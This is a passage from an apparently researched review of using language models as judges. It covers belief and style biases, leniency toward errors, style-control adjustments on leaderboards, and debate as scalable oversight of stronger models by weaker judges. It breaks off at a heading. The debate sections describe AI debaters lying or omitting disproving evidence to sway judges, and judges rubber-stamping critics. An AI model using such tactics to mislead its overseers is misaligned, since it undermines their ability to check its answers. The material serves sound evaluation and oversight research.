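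There are no facts about an invented person, so these changes must come from what the training taught the model to believe. The average shifts were much smaller than in these examples, roughly 1.0 to 1.7 points. The training was also very intensive, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and 500 through the critical ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that belief can cause the bias, but weaker evidence of its usual size.

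The same thing happened when models judged debates. Zahraei and colleagues wrote speeches with identical structures for the true and false sides of a claim, and swapped the speeches' positions. On claims about harmful stereotypes, GPT-4o mini scored the true side 2.05 points higher than the false side, and OLMo scored it 0.36 points higher. OLMo's gap grew to 2.86 points when it had to explain its reasoning.

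A judge's bias toward its own beliefs helps it pick the true side when those beliefs are right, but makes it worse at recognising which debater argued better. In a debate on the minimum wage, where experts disagree, the bias would just give one side an advantage. It may also partly explain why the judge used by Carro and colleagues so often picked the same side of a question.

Most of the detailed results concern small open models and claims that are plainly false or harmful, so stronger judges may be less biased, and contested questions may produce smaller gaps. People also accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. The human raters avoided this bias in the bleach example, but a single sentence that gives no reasons is easier to judge fairly than a long argument for a conclusion the reader likes.

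### Models and people judging the same arguments

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 model judges with people on 631 opening debate speeches averaging about 600 words. Human experts gave 152 of them, and older software produced the rest. Fifteen annotators had scored each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it opened the case for its side.

The best models agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. However, strong models tended to give lower scores than the annotators did, especially to machine-made speeches. Qwen2.5-72B and the annotators both gave speeches by human experts about 4 on average. But the model gave speeches by GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than the annotators did. The model's scores may have been too low, or the annotators may have been too generous to weak arguments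 that read smoothly.

The best judge also depends on whether the evaluator needs scores or a ranking. Llama-3.1-8B matched the annotators' scores better than the larger Llama-3.1-70B, but its ranking of the speeches was further from theirs. The 8B model's scores were distributed more like the annotators' scores, which improved its match on scores but not on ranking.

Five of the strongest judges then rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so people may not share this preference. The experts' speeches were transcripts of spoken debates, while GPT-4.1's had clear paragraphs, three arguments and a summary. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that style may have raised the scores. They tested only opening speeches, so their results don't show whether the judges can follow a rebuttal.

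A single score for a speech can't show whether the judge valued its reasoning or its delivery. Ocampo and colleagues, whose models judged logic, rhetoric and dialectic separately, found almost no difference between the three for their best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama:

| Quality judged | Verdicts matching the crowd worker's | Correlation with the crowd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 53.0% | 0.474 |
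| Rhetoric | 52.8% | 0.476 |
| Dialectic | 53.0% | 0.469 |

Llama may judge all three qualities equally well, or its three verdicts may all reflect one general impression. An evaluator could test this by checking how often Llama's three verdicts on the same pair differ, and whether people's verdicts differ on the same pairs. Adding narrower questions to the prompt, such as whether the premises were sufficient, barely changed Llama's average agreement with the crowd (52.4% with them, 52.3% without).

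Two weaker models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, chose the second argument more often whatever quality they were judging. They still matched 39% to 45% of the crowd's choices, partly because the crowd also chose the second argument about 40% of the time. But the rankings based on their verdicts were almost unrelated to the crowd's.

### Missing an error and excusing it

A judge can approve a flawed argument because they didn't find the flaw, or because they found it and gave a high score anyway. Suppose two judges each see 100 arguments with one serious error. Judge X finds 40 of the errors and rejects those arguments. Judge Y finds 90 but excuses 50 of them. If d is the share of errors a judge finds and g is the share of found errors that the judge excuses, then

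share of flawed arguments approved = (1 − d) + d × g

Both judges approve 60 of the 100. Judge X needs help finding errors, for example from source documents, more time or greater knowledge of the subject. Judge Y needs a clear rule about how heavily to penalize an error.

Zahraei and colleagues found many judgements like Y's when they examined the explanations models gave for scoring bare assertions 5 or more. In 88% of these cases, the model acknowledged that the argument had no evidence but still gave it a high score, often because the claim was generally accepted. In the rest, it credited the argument with studies or expert support that the text did not mention.

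An evaluator can measure the two failures separately by planting an error and reading the judge's explanation as well as its score. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) counts an error as found only if the explanation identifies that specific error, not if it just calls the other answer "more accurate" or complains about something else. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges noticed when an answer relied on a clause that was no longer in force. One judge, Gemma, objected to 76% of the faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 24%. The exact figures are uncertain because the automatic scorer agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies.

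The judge model should also write its explanation before its score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns that if a model gives the score first, it will then produce reasons to justify that score.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses signal detection theory, without relying on explanations, to separate a judge's leniency from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This can show whether a plausible explanation made the judge more lenient or less discerning. The same distinction mattered when Ho and colleagues made their judges stricter.

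A generous score isn't always a mistake, because experts can disagree about how serious a fault is. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a candidate in a Thai bar exam applied a legal exception correctly but didn't cite its section number. One examiner scored the answer 1, while the other two scored it 7 and 8. Three model judges all noticed the missing citation and treated it as a modest fault. A rubric that specified the penalty could settle this disagreement, but more careful reading wouldn't.

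Leniency is easier to identify as an error when graders share a standard. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade high-school maths answers. Two human graders gave the same score to 82% of a sample of 50 answers and never differed by two points or more. None of the models matched the expert score more than 38% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the expert by at least two points in 64 cases. The researchers attributed 26 of these to disagreement over how severely to treat an error, often because the model gave credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, the model was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

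Telling a lenient judge to be more careful may not help if it mistakes faults for strengths. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that gave a piece of work 4 out of 5 and praised its faulty error handling as "defensive". A rubric could say that this kind of error handling counts as a fault. If the judge recognises faults but still excuses them, an evaluator could have it list them and calculate the score from the list by a fixed rule.

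This difference may also explain why separate ratings helped GPT-4 but not the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment. GPT-4 sometimes pointed out the major errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one. A separate accuracy rating kept length from outweighing those errors. The crowd workers seem to have missed most of the errors, and asking them for a separate rating didn't help them find any.

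## Separating style from substance by rewriting and statistics

Evaluators can test whether style sways a judge by changing only a text's layout or length and checking whether the verdict changes. A stable verdict doesn't show that the judge is following the reasoning, because a judge that ignored the text would also give one. Evaluators therefore also need to test edits that break the argument but keep the style. On a public leaderboard, where users have already voted on finished texts, evaluators can instead estimate the effect of style and subtract it, though this may also remove some of the effect of substance.

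### The two-way rewriting test

An edit that changes only the style should leave the judge's score where it was, and an edit that damages only the content should lower it. Here is one short argument with an edit of each kind:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The town should raise its flood wall from five metres to six. The worst flood on record reached 5.4 metres, so a six-metre wall would have kept it out. |
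| Restyled | Recommendation: raise the flood wall from five metres to six. Key evidence: the worst flood on record reached 5.4 metres. Result: a six-metre wall would have kept it out. |
| Damaged | The town should raise its flood wall from five metres to six. The worst flood on record reached 6.4 metres, so a six-metre wall would have kept it out. |

The restyled version makes the same claims under tidy labels. The damaged version differs from the original by one digit and reads just as well, but a flood of 6.4 metres would have gone over the new wall. Judges with different habits might give these scores out of ten:

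| How the judge scores | Original | Restyled | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the reasoning | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| The same score for everything | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Extra marks for tidy layout | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Lower marks after any change in wording | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Checking whether a judge follows the reasoning requires both restyling answers and damaging their reasoning, because a judge that gives everything a 7 can pass the first test and a judge that reacts to any change can pass the second.

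Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the two requirements into two numbers:

S = share of verdicts that stay the same after edits that should not matter

R = share of verdicts that change after edits that should matter

Ye and colleagues' robustness rate is a version of S. A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes it after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of S and R is possible, so work on making judges more stable may not have improved their ability to detect a broken argument.

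An evaluator can subtract the rate of unwanted changes (1 − S) from the rate of wanted ones (R), as in the changed-facts test for strategy advice. Both of these useless judges then score zero. The evaluator should also check the direction of each change.

### How often judges notice the damage

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on deciding whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators, rather than a model, decided which edits changed the correct verdict. A judge's pass mark also affects how often its verdicts change, so the researchers asked for graded scores, set the pass mark themselves and compared the judges at similar values of S.

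Verdicts changed after about 5% of the harmless edits (S = 0.945) and 32% of the edits that mattered (R = 0.319). The judges were responding to content, but they missed more than two-thirds of the edits that mattered.

Some of those changes were subtle. If the evidence supports "The method may improve performance in this basin", one kind of edit widens the claim to all basins, while another makes it more forceful, for example by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. All seven judges noticed wider claims more often than more forceful ones, by 0.121 on average. Unsupported confidence was therefore harder to detect, which is a concern for anyone using models to judge debates.

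Judges do not always notice larger changes, though these should be easier to detect. When Ho and colleagues altered proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4 approved almost none of them. But in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed one answer in each of 493 health conversations, kept the rubric the same, and found that the judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of cases. Sensitivity in one test is therefore a poor guide to sensitivity in another, so evaluators should test their chosen judge on the kind of text it will read. The tool described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates edits to both substance and style, including reversals, paraphrases and changes of layout or length.

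Evaluators also have to decide which edits count as style. "The wall will hold" differs from "The wall should hold" only in confidence. If the judge is meant to assess reasoning, it should give certainty without evidence a lower score. Chen and colleagues count this kind of edit as a change of content, while the largest test of style in research proposals counts it as style.

### SciStyleBench

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built that test, SciStyleBench, from 600 ideas in papers from two machine-learning conferences. They used DeepSeek-V3 to prepare 15 versions of each idea. Some versions change only the presentation, by adding words, confidence, a grand vision or talk of novelty. Others change the substance. A "hollow" version loses its supporting content, a "flawed" one gains a logical error and an "enriched" one gains useful information. The rest combine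 changes, such as a hollow idea with a grand vision.

Judges scored each version on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues then calculated three measures.

The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how far scores move when only the style changes:

SBI = average of |(restyled score − plain score) − (paraphrase score − plain score)|

The plain score cancels out, so this is just the average gap between the restyled version and an ordinary paraphrase. Lower is better.

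The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance gets the higher score. The pairs compare enriched versions with plain ones, plain with hollow, and plain with flawed.

The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain prose outscores a weak idea in persuasive prose. Ties count as failures in both SRR and AWR.

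A low SBI is not enough to show that a judge is fair. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, had an SBI of only 0.078 when it also received a fixed set of background papers, but its SRR and AWR were both zero. It barely distinguished between the proposals, though it would have seemed exceptionally fair by SBI alone.

To make judges less sensitive to style, Ji and colleagues trained a small model to write a note about each proposal. The note names the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral writing and warns the judge about it, for example by telling it not to reward elaboration. The judge still reads the full proposal and does not change in any other way. These are the results without and with the notes, averaged over three settings that gave the judge different background literature:

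| Judge | SBI (lower is better) | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64, then 0.38 | 0.80, then 0.89 | 0.90, then 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98, then 0.62 | 0.14, then 0.57 | 0.12, then 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28, then 0.51 | 0.46, then 0.88 | 0.57, then 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37, then 0.49 | 0.62, then 0.69 | 0.63, then 0.83 |
| Average | 0.566, then 0.501 | 0.504, then 0.759 | 0.554, then 0.899 |

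The notes helped every judge recognise substance, and Llama improved greatly. But they made only the two small judges less sensitive to style. Style affected the scores given by Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2 more than before, an increase that the average does not show.

An SBI of zero is neither a realistic target nor a good one. A judge whose scores vary from run to run will have a positive SBI even if it is unbiased. Clarity scores changed most, and a padded proposal may really be less clear. Human annotators who checked 320 of the rewrites also found that about 7% had changed the substance.

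AWR has a different weakness, which is that the weak idea is always written in persuasive prose, so a judge can win every comparison by marking such prose down. Something like this happened when a strong general-purpose model wrote the notes instead of the trained one. Qwen3.5-4B's AWR rose to a perfect 1.00, but its SBI doubled to 1.28 and its SRR fell from 0.80 to 0.50. The notes had probably led it to penalize style in general. Adding pairs with the strong idea in showy prose and the weak one in plain prose would catch this.

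When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, restyling changed about 16% of the places in the top 30. A laboratory with money for 30 projects would therefore replace about five of them because of writing style.

### Prompts and repeated judgements

Training a model to write notes takes work, so evaluators usually try a better prompt first. In SciStyleBench, asking judges to think about style before scoring raised average SRR only from 0.50 to 0.55 and AWR from 0.55 to 0.57.

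*Judging the Judges* compared a plain prompt with eight other ways of running a judge. These included a five-part rubric, step-by-step analysis before the verdict, votes among several runs or models, and judging each pair in both orders. If the two orders gave different verdicts, the result was a tie. A "combined" method used the rubric, the step-by-step analysis and both orders.

The study used two sets of answer pairs. MT-Bench has human preferences, and the sample contained 400 pairs. LLMBar has pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels:

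| Judge | MT-Bench: plain prompt | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar: plain prompt | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |

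Step-by-step analysis never lowered agreement for these older models, though several of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, it also made a much newer judge, Claude Opus 4.8, better at ranking LMCA's expert-rated critiques.

The combined method was best for three judges on MT-Bench and made three judges worse on LLMBar. Ties explain much of this difference. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a method that produces more ties can match their verdicts better. Every LLMBar pair has one better answer, so every tie is an error. An evaluator should therefore check how often two arguments are equally good before adopting a rule that turns doubtful verdicts into ties.

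The combined method gave Claude its best agreement with people on MT-Bench but also increased its bias towards style. *Judging the Judges* measured this bias as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, when both had the same content. Claude's bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73 with the combined method, but fell to 0.49 with step-by-step analysis. The people who labelled MT-Bench may also have favoured style, which would increase their agreement with a judge that has the same bias.

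The same study tested whether judges value length or completeness. In 50 pairs, a model padded an answer to nearly three times its length without adding facts. In another 25, the researchers cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the cut one at least 88% of the time, but a judge that always picked the longer text would do the same. The padded pairs distinguish the two preferences because the longer answer contains no extra facts. With the plain prompt, both Gemini models and Llama favoured padding, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer. The combined method pushed both Claude and GPT-4o towards padding. None of the methods reduced the preference for length across all the judges.

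### Training a judge on expert ratings

Researchers can train a judge on texts whose writing quality doesn't match the quality of their reasoning, instead of warning it about style. LMCA contains many fluent critiques that experts rated close to zero. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used these ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B.

The model rated each critique with one digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. The researchers then averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If it gave 6 and 8 a 50% chance each, its rating was 7. Training moved the probabilities towards the expert's rating, with some credit for nearby digits because the expert's rating is uncertain. If only the average had mattered, the model could have scored well on a middling critique by dividing its probability between very low and very high ratings.

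The researchers repeated this with five different splits of the critiques into training and test sets, and ranking errors on the test critiques fell every time. The trained model closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8.

Most of the improvement was on weak critiques. The untrained Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the worthless model-written critiques in one test set and 10% of the human-written ones, and the trained model gave none of them a score that high.

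Researchers used model judges to select LMCA's model-written critiques, which could produce the same gap. The gap therefore does not establish that model-written prose had fooled Qwen and that training fixed the problem. Suppose models write 1,000 bad critiques and a typical model judge overrates 50. If the researchers keep those 50 and 50 others, judges will overrate half of the bad critiques in the dataset, compared with 5% of the original 1,000. Human-written critiques that did not go through this selection would seem less deceptive even if they were just as well written. The real selection was weaker than in this example and did not target Qwen specifically, so style may still explain part of the gap.

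Training could also have taught Qwen a shortcut, such as giving low marks to anything that sounds like a model. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the critiques and translated them into Mandarin. The trained model still did better than the untrained one on the paraphrases, so it had not just memorised the wording of its training examples. In Mandarin, it did worse than the untrained model on two of the five divisions.

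Those runs had gone through the training critiques only three times. On one division, the researchers trained for longer:

| Ranking error | Before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The mixed Mandarin results may therefore come partly from stopping too early, though this is only one of the five divisions.

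Stable ratings under paraphrase don't prove that the judge follows the argument. Qwen's ratings also barely changed under paraphrase before training, when it gave top marks to many worthless critiques. A paraphrase keeps the type of objection, the number of points and often the fluency. If a judge gives high marks to any critique that accuses a position of relying on an unstated moral claim, it will also give them to every paraphrase of that critique.

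This experiment lacks the damaging edit. LMCA contains something close to one in its two similar critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, which experts rated very differently. An evaluator could collect or write many such pairs and test whether the trained judge separates them. The evaluator could also check whether the judge now underrates *good* critiques written by models, which would be an over-correction.

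### Adjusting ratings for style

The operators of Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena or LMArena, can't rewrite every answer that users have voted on. They adjust the ratings instead. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, called style control, which adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = σ(θi − θj + β·(xi − xj))

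The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns log-odds into a probability. The strengths θ work as before, x describes the style of each answer, and β measures how much a difference in style changes the log-odds of winning.

Suppose model A wins 65% of its comparisons with model B. The log-odds of A winning are ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62. If A's answers are longer, and the formula attributes 0.45 of the 0.62 to length, 0.17 remains. That corresponds to a win rate of about 54%, so most of A's lead disappears.

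β can be estimated because answers from the same model vary in length. If models tend to win more when their answers are longer than usual for them, β will be positive. If each model's answers never varied in length, the votes could not be used to separate the effect of length from the quality of the model.

Li and colleagues adjusted for the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each of these four features, they divided the difference between the two answers being compared by the sum of their values, so 500 words against 520 counts as a difference of 0.02, and 20 words against 40 counts as 0.33. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

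According to *RSI Arena* (2026), style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025. The same method can correct other biases. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported that Arena had added terms to correct for two biases in votes from one new source. Users there favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

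An estimate of β for one kind of task may be wrong for another. In August 2025, Arena made unadjusted ratings the default for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. An evaluator who wants to adjust debate results for style would need to estimate β from debates.

### When the longer answer is better

Style control doesn't show why longer answers win. If A's answers are longer because they address the strongest objection, and users vote for A for that reason, the formula still attributes 0.45 to length, so A loses credit for good reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of step-by-step explanations, which can make an answer both longer and better. Arena's *sentiment control*, which extends the method to the tone of answers, has the same limitation, because positive answers may also be better.

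The best recent evidence on this comes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on 116 models. When they adjusted for formatting, length and language together, 36 models moved at least ten places in the ranking. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

If the adjustment had mainly removed bias, the new ranking should agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. It didn't. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of many benchmarks, the rank correlations were:

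| Compar:IA ranking | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.717 |
| Adjusted for formatting | 0.703 |
| Adjusted for formatting, length and language | 0.635 |

Adjusting for formatting also lowered the ranking's correlation with each of the six other benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues used, though each drop could be due to chance. The benchmarks are an imperfect standard, because a model can be good at mathematics and code and still argue badly. But these results provide no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures ability better.

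The result also depends on which features the researchers include. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted only for formatting, a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of bold text went with 20% higher odds of winning. This fell to 11% when they added length and language. An equivalent increase in vocabulary variety went with 17% higher odds. Vocabulary variety may reflect substance as well as style, because an answer that covers more of a subject often needs more of its technical terms. Adjusting for it could remove what an expert judge would value.

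Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when users voted after one question, but only 3% higher odds when they had asked more than one. For vocabulary variety, the increase in odds fell only from 16% to 14%. Perhaps people who engage for longer pay less attention to how an answer looks. But users choose whether to continue, so other differences between the two groups could explain the smaller association for bold text.

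Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the unadjusted and adjusted rankings side by side. This is sensible because if a model ranks high on both, the measured features probably don't explain its position. A model that moves 40 places between the two needs a closer look before anyone concludes that it was overrated or underrated.

They also point out that separating bias from quality requires an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content the same. Rewriting can therefore help check the statistics. Suppose an evaluator pads a sample of answers until the difference in length matches the usual one between A and B, and finds that padding raises the log-odds of winning by only 0.10. The other 0.35 attributed to length by the formula probably came from things that usually accompany it, such as fuller reasoning. Subtracting 0.10 from 0.62 leaves 0.52, a win rate of about 63%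 instead of 54%. Padding may irritate readers in a way that ordinary long answers don't, so 0.10 could be too low. But if the two estimates are far apart, the evaluator should not treat 54% as A's win rate on substance alone.

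## Whether an opposing critic helps the judge

An opposing critic might help the judge find an error, whereas rewriting texts and adjusting ratings can only show how much style affects the judge. If a critic points out that the new site for the river town's houses is also on the flood plain, the judge only has to check a map. Researchers have mostly studied such critics as a way for people or weaker models to supervise stronger models. Critics have helped some judges a great deal, made no difference to others and badly misled a few.

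### Why refuting a lie might be easier

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models on a debate game. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", since an opponent needs to find only one place where a liar's story doesn't fit the facts.

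One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can add, and can check whether a single number is prime, but can't count that far. Alice must also state how many of the primes are below 500,000 and how many are above. If her two figures add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that range in half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Without Bob, the judge would have to take Alice's word for the total.

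Irving and colleagues also prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to fast calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in games of limited length. A judge who sees only one side's answer can settle only problems in NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. They offer this as an analogy, because real debaters are not perfect, and they leave it to experiments to establish whether lies are easier to refute when people judge.

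In their own experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time after debates in which the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When the liar could change its story, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%. These results are encouraging, but the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels. The experiment also had no condition with a single advocate, so some of the gain may have come just from showing the judge more informative pixels.

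### Why these tests need known answers

An evaluator can measure persuasion without an answer key by counting how often judges change their verdicts, but that count doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. Suppose a judge changes 20 of 100 verdicts after hearing a critic. Accuracy rises by ten points if 15 of the changes correct a mistake and five introduce one, but falls by ten points if those numbers are reversed.

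Researchers therefore use questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. They either hide information from the judge or choose a judge weaker than the debaters. The usual baseline is "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and argued for one answer each, over three rounds of up to 150 words. The judges never saw the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. In the consultancy condition, a single advocate argued for the wrong answer half the time.

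| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single advocate | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. When a single advocate argued without an opponent, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate. This is good evidence that an opponent can make persuasion less harmful, at least on this task.

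The judges couldn't read the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), reviewing this research in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving judges evidence they lacked rather than making them better at checking arguments.

A single advocate could quote the story too, so the quotations alone don't explain why debate did better. But an advocate for a wrong answer can leave out the sentence that disproves it, and an opponent can supply that sentence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. The judge of a minimum-wage debate, by contrast, can read the studies but usually lacks the expertise to tell which one used a sound method, and a quotation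 can't supply that expertise.

Debate doesn't always help, even with a hidden text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier experiments on the same set of questions in which one- or two-turn debates did not significantly improve accuracy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debate without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while the accuracy of judges who heard a single advocate fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

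The debates seem to have corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. The percentages imply that only 92 people judged these debates, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least this well about 9% of the time. Results for model judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### A critic that is free to agree

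In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates in which the judge could see everything. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles. GPT-5 mini debated with the weaker GPT-5 nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. The debaters chose their own positions, and the judge could approve both answers or neither. Verdicts were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and more accurate in only one. Showing the judge the answers without any speeches worked at least as well in nearly every condition.

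The judge did worst when both debaters were wrong. In one set of programming tests, GPT-5 nano judged pairs of proposed solutions. It approved 30% of the wrong ones when it saw only the solutions, 39% when each solution had its own advocate, and 90% after a debate. When neither solution worked, it gave the right verdict 62% of the time with separate advocates and 11% of the time after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw each debater answer the other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. Debate tests that require a winner force the judge to reach that conclusion.

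With Goyal, they then got much better results with stronger models and harder tasks. One copy of the stronger model wrote a solution. Another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with it and explained why. A weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI. In a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they added competition mathematics.

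Each judge's score was its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
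| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

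Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat the author's one-sided defence in five of the eight rows. But a one-sided defence sometimes misled the judge, so it is an easy baseline to beat. In maths, gpt-oss scored about six points higher after a debate than after a defence, but no higher than when it saw the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, full debate raised the score by 15 to 19 points in three rows and by five in a fourth. In the other four, it made almost no difference or lowered the score.

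Rebuttals after the critic's opening changed the score by two points or less in seven of the eight rows and lowered it by five points in the other. An evaluator could therefore get nearly all of the benefit from one critique, which takes much less computation than a full debate.

The size of the gains also depends on the measure. A commenter on the post pointed out that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges that approve about half of the solutions. If half are correct, a judge that approves a random 50% scores 0.50, while one that approves a random 90% scores 0.40, although both are guessing. The researchers replied with accuracy figures. Debate's lead over the one-sided defence was smaller by accuracy, but still about 11 points on both logic tests and eight points for the larger Qwen pair on code.

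Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. It must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check its claims. On code, gpt-oss met neither condition. Its critic was no better than its judge at this task. In a sample of correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself only 31% of the time after a debate, compared with 82% after hearing a defence.

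Even the judges that improved may have done so largely by copying the critic. Their scores were within three points of the critic's. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong on hard questions, which would explain part of the drop, but the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict. On code, the same judge had done its own checking in 98% of the debate verdicts they reviewed. This is weak evidence against copying when the critic is wrong, because the figure covers only correct verdicts.

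If a judge only copies the critic, an evaluator could drop the judge and use the critic's verdict. A separate judge is useful when the critic may be mistaken or dishonest and the judge can notice the problem. This critic had no incentive to mislead. The same commenter objected that the format was closer to a grading aid than adversarial debate.

A less adversarial format may suit the weakest judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but worsened them by 2.8% and 3.7% for stronger judges.

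### Training the critic to win

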